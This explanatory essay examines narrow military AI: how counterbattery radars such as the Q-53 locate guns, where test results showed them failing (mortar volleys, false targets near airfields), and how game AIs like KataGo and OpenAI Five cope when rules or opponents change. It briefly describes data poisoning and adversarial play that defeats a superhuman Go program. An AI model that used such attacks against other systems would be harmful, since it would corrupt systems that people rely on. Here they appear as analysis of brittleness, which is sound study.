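# Narrow military AI and its dependence on human designers

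## What narrow, superhuman and fixed rules mean for a weapon

Narrow military AI is software that armed forces use for one job or a few related ones, such as locating an enemy gun, steering a missile or picking out a vehicle in drone video. Some of this software does its job far better than any person could, but only while the assumptions its designers built in, often years earlier, remain true. When an enemy, the weather or the software's own users make one of those assumptions false, performance can collapse. The software usually cannot repair itself, so people have to find the fault and change it. This dependence on people affects how far a state can safely hand decisions about force to a machine, and the debate about it relies on a few terms that many writers use loosely.

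A machine can beat every human at a task and still be helpless when the task changes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made much the same claim in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), which announced a research programme on the problem. AI systems of the time could outplay world-class humans at Go and chess, but after a significant surprise they kept applying "outmoded techniques until they are retrained". Ted Senator, who managed the programme, asked readers to imagine that the rules of chess changed mid-game, so that the board grew, rooks moved like bishops, or the aim became to capture all the enemy's pawns. A person would start working out how to play the new game, while an ordinary chess program would keep trying to checkmate the king. DARPA was launching a programme and describing the systems of 2019, so its statement is better read as a clear version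 of the claim than as proof of it.

### Narrow, and better than whom

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small set of tasks. This definition is close to that of Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who grade AI systems in *Position* by breadth of tasks and level of performance. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds further conditions, describing narrow AI as performing a single function at human level or better while lacking the human ability to adapt to new goals and contexts. Under that definition, "narrow systems cannot adapt" is automatically true, and no evidence from radar or chess could count for or against it. Defining the term by breadth alone allows the claim to be tested.

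The two approaches also classify real systems differently. *The economic alignment problem* reports that most experts still consider ChatGPT narrow, whereas Morris and colleagues had already placed it at the lowest level of general AI in 2023. The computer inside a gun-locating radar would count as narrow under both approaches.

Superhuman means better than the best people at a stated task, on a stated measure, under stated conditions. A buyer or commander needs all three to learn anything from the word. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four possible readings: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than all of humanity together. Specialists also classify the same machine differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an example of superhuman skill in a single domain. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo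 one level lower, with the top one per cent of skilled adults, and reserve "superhuman" for systems that outperform every human, including the later program AlphaZero.

Claims of superhuman performance are most easily inflated by the conditions of the comparison. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined language tests on which machines had overtaken the "human baseline". On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten such tests, the machines answered the full set of questions, while the people often answered only a small sample, in one case 3%. On another of the ten, the human score came from crowdworkers earning about $3.60 an hour. The scores are long out of date, but a weapons trial could easily repeat the mistake by comparing a new system in clear weather with a bored crew.

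In air combat, for example, a fighter pilot quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called an AI agent's split-second shots a "superhuman capability". The pilot was qualified to judge those shots, but the remark doesn't show how the same software would perform against two opponents or with a faulty sensor. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this problem with every definition of general AI based on beating people at a list of tasks. Whoever claims that a system meets the definition also picks the tasks, and such definitions have never required a system "to face a task its designers did not anticipate", though such tasks arise constantly in war.

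A pocket calculator is a useful first test case because it is superhuman by any definition. Declerck and colleagues remark that outperforming people at arithmetic is relatively easy. Nobody worries that a calculator will fail in battle, because no enemy can change the answer to seven times eight. An enemy could at most get somebody to type in the wrong numbers.

### Four things called rules

Weapons seldom have a subject as safe as arithmetic. When people say that a weapon works under "fixed rules", they may mean any of four things, and an enemy has a different hold on each. (Rules of engagement, in the last row, are the orders that tell soldiers when and against whom they may use force.)

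| What people call a rule | Example | Who can change it | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule of a game | Bishops move diagonally | The organisers, or the players by agreement | Nothing during the game |
| Physical regularity | Gravity and air drag shape the path of an unpowered shell | Nobody | Fire something that flies differently |
| Habit of the opponent | Gun crews stay in place after firing | The opponent, at any moment | Drop the habit, or fake it |
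| Legal rule of engagement | No firing at a launcher beside a school | The weapon's own government and commanders | Park the launcher beside a school |

Chess is a misleading model of war partly because it mixes written rules with habits. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) looks back on the DARPA programme, which ended in 2023, and sorts the surprises that can upset an AI system into eight types, each with an example from chess. One example is a board with extra columns, which breaks the written rules. Another is an opponent who tries a new opening, which is legal and breaks only a habit. A tournament organiser guarantees that surprises like the extra columns never happen, but war has no organiser to do this.

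The laws of physics come closest to guaranteeing fixed rules, because an enemy cannot change them. A counterbattery radar can therefore rely on them when it tracks a shell in flight and traces its path back to the gun. But the calculation assumes an unpowered shell, and it may be wrong if the enemy fires a projectile that steers itself.

Habits are the easiest thing for an enemy to change. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology, recounts a case in Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl's *Policy Roundtable* (2020), a set of essays on AI and international security. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the United States scattered sensors through the jungle to find North Vietnamese supply columns. Some sensors detected truck vibrations, and others detected the ammonia in urine. The North Vietnamese could fool the first kind with empty trucks and the second with animals.

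Some aspects of war are stable enough for machine learning, and others are not. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the institutions that military automation needs, lists conditions that suit machine learning. One is that the thing to be learned should not change rapidly, and the article finds that war regularly violates it. The article also concedes that no war is wholly unconstrained, since geography, shared infrastructure and common practices keep some things stable. That concession deserves more weight than it usually gets. A weapon that relies mainly on ballistics has a more stable basis than one that relies on how the enemy behaved last year, even if the same company built both and advertises them in similar terms.

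### Assumptions, envelopes and repairs

A weapon's "fixed rules" are, more precisely, its operating assumptions, meaning what must be true of the physics, the sensors, the opponent and the task for the system to work as designed. Designers cannot avoid making these assumptions. The computer scientist David Parnas made this case when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody can write fire-control software without assuming things about the enemy's weapons. In a passage quoted in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he says that designers rely on such assumptions when deciding how to recognise a target, how often sensors take readings and how to filter out noise, and that the enemy may be able to change some of the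 underlying facts "on the day of battle".

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system's operating assumptions hold and someone has tested its performance. The system may well work outside the tested range, but nobody has grounds to rely on it there. A rule change is any change, deliberate or not, that makes an operating assumption false. Designer dependence is the need for people outside the system to diagnose the failure and change the system's code, data or training before it works again.

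The failure of an American Patriot system in the 1991 Gulf War shows all of these at once, though no enemy planned it. Engineers first designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and Slayton writes that in that role it ran for a few hours at a time. In the Gulf War the army used it against short-range missiles and left it running for days without a restart, which exposed a timing error in the software. On 25 February 1991 the system missed a missile that struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A software patch reached Dhahran the next day. The operating assumption was short running times, the envelope was a matter of hours, and the rule change was the army's own new use of the system.

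When a machine's assumption fails, people can either restore the old conditions or change the machine, a distinction that is hard to see in the Patriot case. A household thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when its sensor is cold, on the assumption that the air at the sensor is as warm as the air in the room. If someone puts a lamp under it, the heating stays off while the room goes cold. The thermostat cannot identify the cause, but anyone can move the lamp without an engineer's help. At home, restoring the old conditions is nearly always easier than changing the machine. In war, the enemy controls those conditions, so people have to change the machine.

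### Written, trained or still learning

How people build the machine determines who can change it. Programmers spell out every step of a hand-written algorithm, so an engineer can find the line that treats each incoming object as unpowered and rewrite it, if the manufacturer shares the code and someone still knows what the line is for.

A trained and frozen model has no such line. Training adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and developers then lock the numbers before the system enters service. The model can still respond to new inputs, but it treats the same input the same way on the thousandth day as on the first. If every example showed an unpowered shell, the assumption that shells are unpowered comes from the choice of examples. When data in the field stop resembling the examples, which engineers call distribution shift, developers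 usually collect new examples and train the model again. The crew can report the problem but do little else.

A model that learns in use keeps changing its own parameters after delivery, but people still decide what it learns from and what counts as success. An adversary can also influence what the model learns by controlling what it observes. Horowitz and colleagues warn of data poisoning, in which an adversary slips bad examples into training data. A model that trains on the battlefield is exposed to this because the adversary is already active where it collects its data.

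Sales language often blurs the line between these last two kinds. Each self-driving car runs a frozen model until engineers retrain the model on data from the whole fleet and send out a new version. Holder and colleagues therefore class this as adaptation "mediated by developers", although the improvement from one version to the next can sound like learning in use.

Much of the equipment in this debate is older than the present wave of AI, and many engineers would not call it AI. Missy Cummings, an engineer who contributed to the same roundtable as Slayton, says that the rule-based flight control in drones is not AI, and that the Tomahawk cruise missile has only "primitive AI" for matching camera images to stored scenes. Definitions of AI differ. The Pentagon's covers any machine doing tasks that normally require human intelligence, which could include a radar computer. *Stop Saying "AI"*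 (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts one that includes learning from data and improving its own behaviour, which would exclude that computer. The paper rejects another definition partly because it might include a toaster. Morris and colleagues count simple rule-based systems as AI, but not calculators.

An old radar computer is fair evidence about dependence on designers, whatever one calls it. Holder and colleagues describe a single kind of failure, in which a system meets conditions that violate its designers' assumptions or lie outside its training data. In both cases, people set the system's limits before it entered service, and people have to change them.

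It is poorer evidence about how a system fails, how easily an engineer can find the cause and how long the repair takes, because these differ between written code and a trained model. Wood and colleagues' central argument is that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always carry over to another, and they are right.

### Who decides to fire

Autonomy concerns what people let a machine do alone, as distinct from what it can do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though official definitions vary in wording. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, sees military operators moving along this scale as machines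 get faster.

Greater skill does not determine where a weapon belongs on the scale. A gun-locating radar, for example, can be superhuman at its task without firing anything. Morris and colleagues argue that, for AI in general, capability makes new ways of working possible, but designers and users still choose among them.

Having a human in the loop is also separate from depending on human designers. The person in the loop is an operator who has seconds or minutes to judge one attack, while the software depends on engineers who may be far away and may need weeks to update it. A weapon can attack with nobody in the loop and still need those engineers whenever the enemy adopts a new tactic.

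A simple heat-seeking missile is narrow because it only steers towards the strongest source of heat in its view, and superhuman because it corrects its course faster than any pilot could. Its designers assumed that the strongest source would be an aircraft engine. If a pilot releases burning flares that are hotter than the engine, the missile follows a flare as precisely as it would have followed the engine. Nobody can correct its rules in flight. Engineers who study the miss can build a seeker that tells flares from engines, but the other side can then build flares that fool the new seeker.

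Whether such a missile is an autonomous weapon depends on who chose the target. If the pilot picked out an aircraft before launch, a person selected the target and the missile only pursues it. Horowitz and colleagues describe a similar case, an Israeli guided bomb whose makers advertised its AI, although the AI works only in the last stage, to home in on a target that people set beforehand. A missile that flies to an area and finds its own target there clearly fits the definition. A missile that chases a flare is harder to classify, because the pilot chose an aircraft but the missile went after something that nobody on its own side had chosen.

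## Counterbattery radar: how it finds a gun and where it fails

A counterbattery radar finds an enemy gun, mortar or rocket launcher by tracking what the weapon fires. The weapon may be behind a hill 20 kilometres away, but its shell has to climb into the radar's view. A computer can then use part of the shell's measured path to calculate where it began. Armies use the result for counterfire, or shooting back at the weapon. They also run the same calculation forwards to warn troops where the shell will land.

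In 2015, Pentagon testers found that the US Army's newest counterbattery radar often missed mortars that fired together. No enemy can change the physics behind the ballistic calculation, but the software must first decide whether an echo is a shell, and it failed at that step.

### From handwheels to software

During the Second World War, operators of the American SCR-584 radar noticed that they could sometimes see artillery shells in flight. With much effort, they could follow a shell by hand, estimate its direction and look back along that line for the gun. Operators of the US Army's first purpose-built set, the AN/MPQ-10 of 1951, still had to track shells by hand. Locating a mortar took four or five minutes, and the mortar had to fire several rounds in that time.

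The AN/MPQ-4, which entered service in 1958, could locate a mortar from a single round in as little as 20 seconds. It swept two thin, fan-shaped beams across the sky, one about two degrees above the other, so a rising mortar bomb made one blip on the screen and then a second. The operator turned handwheels to lay a pair of lines over each blip. The wheels fed an analogue computer, which extended a straight line through the two points down to the ground and gave the coordinates.

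A mortar bomb climbs so steeply that the first part of its path is nearly straight. The designers' assumption of a straight path was therefore good enough for mortars, but it worked poorly for long-range guns, whose shells fly lower and are exposed to drag and wind for longer. Locating those guns reliably required digital computers, which the army introduced in the early 1980s with two Firefinder radars, the AN/TPQ-36 and the AN/TPQ-37. Operators no longer had to measure each echo by hand.

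### How the computer works back to the gun

The U.S. Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), a manual for radar crews and their commanders, describes how the Firefinders do it:

1. The radar sends out a row of beams that follows the skyline, which the manual calls a search fence. When an object crosses the fence, the software works out its speed, height, distance and direction.
2. The software predicts where the object should be a moment later and sends a beam there to check. It drops anything that does not move like a projectile in free flight.
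3. Further beams follow the shell up its path for three to eight seconds, depending on the radar. Each beam is a cluster of four, and a measurement counts in full only if all four detect the shell close to where the software predicted it.
4. The software finds the flight path that best fits these measurements.
5. It follows that path backwards until it meets the ground on a digital terrain map, and forwards to the point of impact.

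The AN/TPQ-53, or Q-53, is a truck-mounted radar that Lockheed Martin builds to replace both Firefinders. It scans every part of the sky so often that it can build a track without separate checking beams. The later steps are much the same as in the Firefinders.

Bayliss and Cosgrove (1978) give the mathematics of the fitting in *HOWLS LOCATER Computer Program*. They wrote LOCATER, a 7,000-line research program, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for a military project on locating artillery. It shows how the method works but is not the code inside any radar in service. The program describes a shell by up to ten numbers: three for its position, three for its velocity, one to scale the air drag, one for the effects of spin and two for the wind.

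The program starts with a rough curve through a few of the measurements. It calculates where the shell should have been at the moment of each measurement and compares the results with what the radar recorded. It then solves for the small change in the ten numbers that would best remove the differences, applies it and repeats the process. Bayliss and Cosgrove usually stopped once another round would have moved the estimated position by less than half a metre. The program could also discard measurements far from the fitted curve, which was useful when echoes from an aircraft had got mixed in.

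Two kinds of error remain. Radar noise and small differences between rounds scatter the calculated gun positions around a centre, while a fault in the flight model shifts that centre away from the gun. Averaging over more rounds reduces the scatter but not the shift, so a radar with a wrong model can give consistent positions that are all off in the same direction.

Bayliss and Cosgrove looked for such shifts by feeding LOCATER artificial flight paths from a far more detailed model that the army's ballistics laboratory had built. They knew where each artificial shell had started, so they could measure how far the program missed and trace the miss to a particular simplification. They could not copy the detailed model into the program, because it needs facts such as the type of shell, which a radar does not have in advance. The program therefore depended on its designers even without enemy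 interference. People found its faults by comparing its answers with the known starting points, which are not available in battle.

### A worked example

A simplified case shows how the calculation succeeds and how it fails. Suppose that a gun at x = 0 fires a shell over flat ground at 300 metres per second forwards and 300 upwards, and ignore the air altogether. The forward speed then stays the same, while gravity takes 9.81 metres per second off the upward speed every second. After five seconds:

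- distance: x = 300 × 5 = 1,500 m
- height: 300 × 5 − ½ × 9.81 × 5² ≈ 1,377 m
- upward speed: 300 − 9.81 × 5 ≈ 251 m/s

The radar picks up the shell at this moment. A few measurements give its position and velocity, but they do not show when the gun fired. The software has to solve for the number of seconds, s, since the shell was at ground level:

1,377 − 251s − ½ × 9.81s² = 0

The answer is s = 5. In five seconds the shell covered 300 × 5 = 1,500 metres, so it was fired from 1,500 − 1,500 = 0, the gun's position.

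Now suppose a motor in the shell had raised its forward speed to 400 metres per second at the four-second mark, before tracking began. At five seconds the shell has travelled 300 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,600 metres forward. Its height and upward speed are the same as before, so the software again calculates that the flight began five seconds earlier. But the measured forward speed is now 400 metres per second, so the software places the gun at 1,600 − 400 × 5 = −400 metres, which is 400 metres behind its true position.

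The measurements contain no sign of the mistake. From the fourth second onwards, the shell flies exactly like an ordinary one fired at 400 metres per second from a gun 400 metres further back, so tracking it for longer would only confirm the wrong answer. The predicted point of impact is still correct, because both calculations assume unpowered flight, and that assumption is false only for the part of the flight before tracking began. If the motor had fired during tracking, the measurements before and after would have belonged to two different curves, and the poor fit would have been a warning.

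Assuming the wrong ground height can cause a similar error. In one case from the U.S. Army manual, a weapon stands at 1,500 feet but the computer assumes 1,000, so it traces the shell's path back past the weapon to the lower level. With the shell in the example above, that 500-foot difference would put the gun about 150 metres too far back, and the error would be larger for a flatter shot. An accurate terrain map removes the error.

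These calculations leave out a great deal. Real radars model drag, and their designers allow for the munitions they know about. Ordinary artillery rockets also have motors, yet the Q-53 located single rockets within the permitted error in its 2015 test. The example goes wrong because nobody expected the motor. Bayliss and Cosgrove considered guided projectiles in 1978. Their program could report a point partway along the path instead of the launch point, but somebody had to know that the projectile was guided and choose that option.

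### The 2015 test

The fullest public evidence on how such a radar performs comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges equipment independently of the service buying it. The army first put the Q-53 through an operational test in spring 2014. The radar did so badly on false targets, reliability and cybersecurity that the army postponed the decision on full production. By then it had already sent 38 early versions to units in answer to an urgent request from a combat theatre.

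DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) covers the second attempt, in June 2015 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Two five-soldier crews ran the radars for 500 hours, day and night, moving often, while gun crews fired 1,542 mortar rounds, artillery shells and rockets. The rockets were types that potential enemies use, and the mortar rounds and shells were American substitutes for enemy munitions. In almost a fifth of the data, part of the projectile's flight lay outside the sector the radar was searching. DOT&E kept those cases because they would occur in war.

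The Q-53 detected and located weapons better than any observer could by eye or ear, but only when they fired one round at a time. Against such fire, it met or came close to the army's requirement to detect 85% of projectiles. Under most conditions it also located the weapon within the permitted error, which was 30 metres in its more accurate modes, or 0.3% of the distance for weapons far away.

Armies often fire in volleys, with several weapons side by side shooting at one target at once. At Yuma, testers fired weapons in groups of three. All three fired the first round on command, and each crew then fired nine more as fast as it could load. The Q-53 performed adequately against artillery volleys, though less well when it searched in all directions. Its detection rate for mortar volleys was far below 85%, and DOT&E judged it "not operationally effective" against them.

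The likely cause was the short interval between mortar rounds, which followed one another about twice as fast as the artillery shells. The radar could register several of them as one large object, which looks more like an aircraft than a mortar bomb, so the software tracked it but reported no weapon. DOT&E observed that an attentive operator might have noticed the tracks on the screen, but the radar would not have supplied a location to shoot at.

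Filtering out aircraft is sensible, but this filter failed because it relied on the assumption that each echo came from one projectile. Volley fire, which breaks that assumption, is an old and standard technique, and DOT&E noted that many potential enemies use it.

The army's written requirements did not mention volleys. They did call for tracking six projectiles at once, and when six weapons in six different places fired together, the radar performed as well as it did against single shots. The engineers' adherence to the requirements can explain only part of these results, because the radar also handled most artillery volleys, which the requirements left out.

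By the time of the report, the army had drafted a volley requirement. It applied only to projectiles separated by more than a set interval, and half of the mortar rounds in the Yuma volleys had been closer together than that. A radar could therefore meet the requirement and still miss much of what it had missed in the test. Writing down the operating envelope is useful, but it can leave out conditions that occur in war.

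### Labels and false targets

The Q-53 must also identify the type of weapon that fired, since commanders use this to choose a response and to judge what sort of unit they face. The software labels a projectile as a mortar round unless it receives information indicating otherwise. It correctly labelled every mortar round fired singly, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a radar that labelled everything a mortar round would do the same. For single artillery shells and rockets, the radar missed the 85% requirement in nearly every mode.

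False targets were the more dangerous fault. A false target is a report of a weapon firing when none has fired. The army allowed one for every 12 hours of operation. DOT&E recorded these averages per 12 hours:

| Search mode | First test, 2014 | Second test, 2015 | 2015, near an airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full circle | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quarter circle, normal | 20.6 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Quarter circle, short range | 32.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

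Away from the airfield, two of the three modes met the limit on false targets in 2015, but the short-range mode exceeded it more than sixfold. One radar in that mode produced 23 false targets in 1.8 hours, and nobody could establish why. Without that episode, the mode's false-target rate was still 3.6. The airfield figures come from fewer hours of testing, only 11 of them in the full-circle mode, and the testers could not match the false targets to particular aircraft. Still, DOT&E judged the increase from 0.7 to 6 in the normal mode too large to attribute to chance.

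When the radar reported a false target as a normal one, the operator could not tell it from a real one because both appeared as a set of coordinates. The unit might take cover needlessly or fire where there was no enemy, and after enough false reports it might stop trusting the radar.

Crews can only catch the radar's errors with evidence from another source. The army's base-defence system, which warns soldiers of incoming fire, can require two sensors to agree before it sounds an alarm. The U.S. Army manual suggests sending a drone to confirm or reject a radar fix. Neither method makes the radar itself more accurate, but each adds an independent check before someone acts on its report, though people may not have time to use it.

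Counterbattery radar misses volleys when its software classifies shells as aircraft, and it reports false targets near airfields when the software classifies aircraft as shells. Changing the classification threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Engineers can reduce both at once only by finding a better way to tell shells from aircraft.

### Who repaired it, and how

The soldiers at Yuma could deal with breakdowns. The radar stopped working eight times in 500 hours, and five of these were software failures, which were fixed by restarting the system. The radar was down for about four hours in total, so it was available 99% of the time. A commander back from its first operational deployment, in Iraq, told Inside Defense and other reporters that it was "exceptionally reliable". A radar can be this reliable and still have all the faults above, because restarting it doesn't change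 the rules it uses to sort echoes.

The army's program office and the manufacturer were responsible for changing those rules. DOT&E recorded plans for software upgrades to handle mortar volleys, false targets in the short-range mode and false targets from aircraft. The program office had found another fault before the test began. To aim its beams just above the terrain, the radar calculated the height of the ground point by point, but it based each height partly on the one before, so errors built up. The errors hardly mattered on flat ground, but in mountains they could raise the beams so high that most projectiles passed underneath. The fault affected 18 of the 188 firing missions at Yuma, and engineers were already testing a correction.

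Such repairs can work very well. According to DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*, the contractor began correcting the software after the 2014 test, and the overall rate of false targets dropped from 16.6 to 2.1 per 12 hours. But the correction took about a year, in peacetime, and showing that it had worked took another month of live firing on a range where the testers knew exactly who had fired and when.

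A software fix can also create new problems. Engineers had optimised the older AN/TPQ-37 for fast, low-flying shells and rockets, and its software filtered out everything else. After the radar entered service, the U.S. Army patched the software so that it could locate mortars as well. The patch removes part of the filter, so more clutter appears on the screen during heavy fire, and the Army's manual relies on crew training to compensate. In 2015, the manual still had no accuracy figures for mortars because nobody had fully tested the patch.

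### What has changed since 2015

The Yuma results are for the radar as it was more than a decade ago. Defense News' *Counter fire radar struggles against volley fired mortars* (February 2016) reported that the army had a plan to fix the volley problem. It is hard to tell from public documents whether the plan succeeded.

The Department of Defense's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2019), a progress report to Congress, states that the army had delivered 115 of 189 radars by February 2020, that the program had no significant software problems, and that the radar had met the minimum standard on every measure listed. Those measures cover range, accuracy, reliability, protection and maintenance, but not volleys or false targets.

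Some of the standards had also changed. In 2015 the army wanted an average of 185 hours between breakdowns, and the radar averaged 62.5. The later standard was 91 hours, and the minimum for availability fell from 95% to 90%. Relaxing the reliability figure had some justification, since DOT&E had pointed out that it was stricter than the availability target required. But "requirement met" can mean that engineers improved the machine, that officials relaxed the requirement, or some of each, so anyone judging a weapon by that phrase needs both versions of the requirement.

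The Q-53 has also been used to track drones, which it was not originally designed to do. In a 2016 experiment at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, it tracked several drones and passed their positions to a command post while still tracking rockets, shells and mortar rounds. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, explained that tracking drones is a different task because a shell moves fast along a path fixed in advance by the laws of motion, whereas a small drone at the same height may turn, fly slowly or hover.

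Lockheed Martin (2016) credited the radar's electronically steered antenna with allowing the company to "constantly evolve" the software as threats change. This is a manufacturer's account of a demonstration, and it gives no rates of missed drones or false alarms to compare with the Yuma figures. It does make clear that engineers turned the radar into a drone detector by writing software for an antenna that could already pick up drones.

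The newest published test results appear to be those in DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar*, which describes trials held from 12 July to 6 August 2021. The version tested had new hardware and software to extend the radar's range. Preliminary data showed that it performed better than the 2015 version and exceeded its reliability requirement. However, civilians operated the radar, and the trials were meant to set a baseline for a further upgrade to its receiver. DOT&E concluded that the longer-range version's effectiveness "cannot yet be evaluated" and asked for a full operational test with enemy munitions and countermeasures.

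The army now calls the Q-53 a multi-mission radar. *ILSC Weapon Systems ensures supportability and readiness for AN/TPQ-53 multi-mission radar* (Henderson, 2026) describes current work on a standard generator and cooling unit for it. The radar has very probably improved a good deal since Yuma, but the public evidence does not show by how much, or whether it can now pick out a mortar volley.

### What the coordinates leave out

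Even a correct radar fix shows only that a weapon fired from a certain point at a certain moment. *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an article by the artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, explains that the radar does not show what else is at that point or whether the weapon is still there. The fix may fall in an area where the commander's orders forbid firing, or on ground that the launcher left a minute ago.

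The radar's margin of error makes the gun's surroundings matter more. According to the U.S. Army manual, half of the Firefinders' fixes on a gun 20 kilometres away should fall within 70 metres of it and nine in ten within 180 metres. In a town, a circle with a 180-metre radius contains many buildings. The Q-53's requirements are somewhat tighter, but they too limit the median error, so half of the fixes can exceed that limit.

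To keep its lists short, the software can also average a new location with a stored one less than 200 metres away, on the assumption that both come from the same place. If two mortars stand 150 metres apart, the stored point may fall between them, where there is no weapon. Operators can switch the averaging off to separate neighbouring weapons, but they must first suspect that there is more than one.

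People currently supply most of the missing context. The radar sends coordinates to a counterfire cell, which checks them, and other staff check that no friendly aircraft is in the way before a gun crew fires. The Lieber Institute article describes three AI systems that the US military wants to use to speed this up. Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and ranks possible targets. TITAN, an intelligence ground station, can combine a Q-53 fix with other evidence to produce a recommendation. ASTARTE tracks the airspace in real time and warns of conflicts.

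If these systems work as their developers intend, a commander will know more about a firing point before deciding whether to shell it. They are meant to provide a different kind of information from the radar, which uses ballistics to calculate where a shell came from. A model of the shell's flight can't show whether the launcher has moved or who lives next to it, because those facts depend on what people on the ground are doing.

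## Game-playing systems when the rules or the opponent change

In games, unlike in war, researchers can change the rules and the opponent separately. When the publisher of the video game Dota 2 changed the game's rules, engineers at the AI company OpenAI had to rework their program, but they knew what had changed and could have it playing well again within days. In Go, the rules stayed the same, but researchers searched for a new way to play against a superhuman program and won 97% of their games. A year and a half of repairs did not remove the weakness.

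### Self-play, search and where the rules enter

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to enclose territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain how it learned the game, by a method much like AlphaZero's. Given a position, KataGo's neural network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training repeats four steps:

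1. From the current position, the program follows promising moves down a branching tree of continuations, adding one new position at a time. Programmers call each trip down the tree a visit.
2. The network estimates the chance of winning from the new position, and the program uses the estimate to revise its rating of the moves that led there.
3. After many visits, the program plays a move that the search favours. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
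4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later, so it spends most of its visits on B. Training then raises the probability of B and lowers that of A, and the next search starts from a better guess. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate. By 2022 KataGo had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on one powerful graphics processor (GPU), and it was far stronger than any person.

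Nobody has to teach such a program strategy, but people write the rules into it in several places. Throughout its search, the program uses a simulator to get the legal moves and the position that follows each one. The network's outputs correspond to a fixed list of moves, and its inputs have a fixed format. KataGo's inputs include a hand-made marker for stones that an opponent can catch in a "ladder", a chasing sequence that beginners learn. Programmers had reason to add it, because ladders can be hard even for superhuman programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that one of them, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled ladders. People also have to define what counts as winning.

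If the rules change, a programmer, or nowadays a language model, can write a new simulator from the new rulebook. The network is harder to replace because its parameters were learned from millions of games under the old rules. With a new simulator and the old network, the search would still play legal moves and could find a win a few moves away, but beyond that it would rely on evaluations learned under the old rules.

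### OpenAI Five and its surgeries

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. Valve, the publisher, regularly changes the heroes, the map and the items players can buy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI's program OpenAI Five learned the game through self-play between June 2018 and April 2019. On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

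The match used a reduced version of the game. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and its engineers had excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts set the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI then let the public play against the program under these limits for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

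About every two weeks during those ten months, a change made the existing network unusable as it was. Engineers redesigned part of the network, added a part of the game they had left out, or had to move to a new version from Valve. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken too long. The team later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version in two months, so restarting after each of twenty major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to about 40.

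The engineers used a set of techniques that they called surgery. They carried out more than twenty successful operations, along with many that failed. The aim was to build a new network that fitted the changed game and played as well as the old one. Where only the network's design had changed, they could state the requirement exactly:

new network(observation) = old network(observation), for every observation

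The simplest operation adds an input. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies a hero's health, 0.5, by a weight of 2, and the distance to an enemy, 0.3, by a weight of −1:

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7

The engineers now want to add the time until certain neutral creatures appear on the map, currently 0.9. They give the new input a weight of zero:

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.7

While the new input's weight is zero, the input doesn't affect the result, so the program plays exactly as before. Further training moves the weight away from zero if the information is useful.

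When the engineers doubled the size of the network's memory, they gave the new units small random weights, because weights of zero would have kept those units permanently identical to one another. They also checked that the program's skill didn't noticeably drop. They could not remove most parts of the network, so it kept receiving obsolete inputs, which they set to constant values.

Surgery preserves what the network already does but adds no knowledge of the new game, which the program has to acquire by playing it. For some changes, including new versions from Valve, the engineers could switch all the training games at once, because the old network played well enough to adapt as training continued. Where they could, they introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from zero to 100%. They had learned to do this after giving the network control of "buyback",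 which returns a dead hero to the game. The network used buyback badly at first, then adjusted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused it, and its overall skill fell.

In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) cites the surgeries as evidence of brittleness, writing that the model would frequently struggle with even modest changes without engineering work or retraining. His claim is somewhat stronger than what Berner and colleagues report, since the old network coped tolerably with new versions, although training continued and engineers had adapted the system to the new items and actions. A better example of brittleness is a match in which OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes. The audience picked a bad team, and the program kept using familiar tactics that did not suit those heroes.

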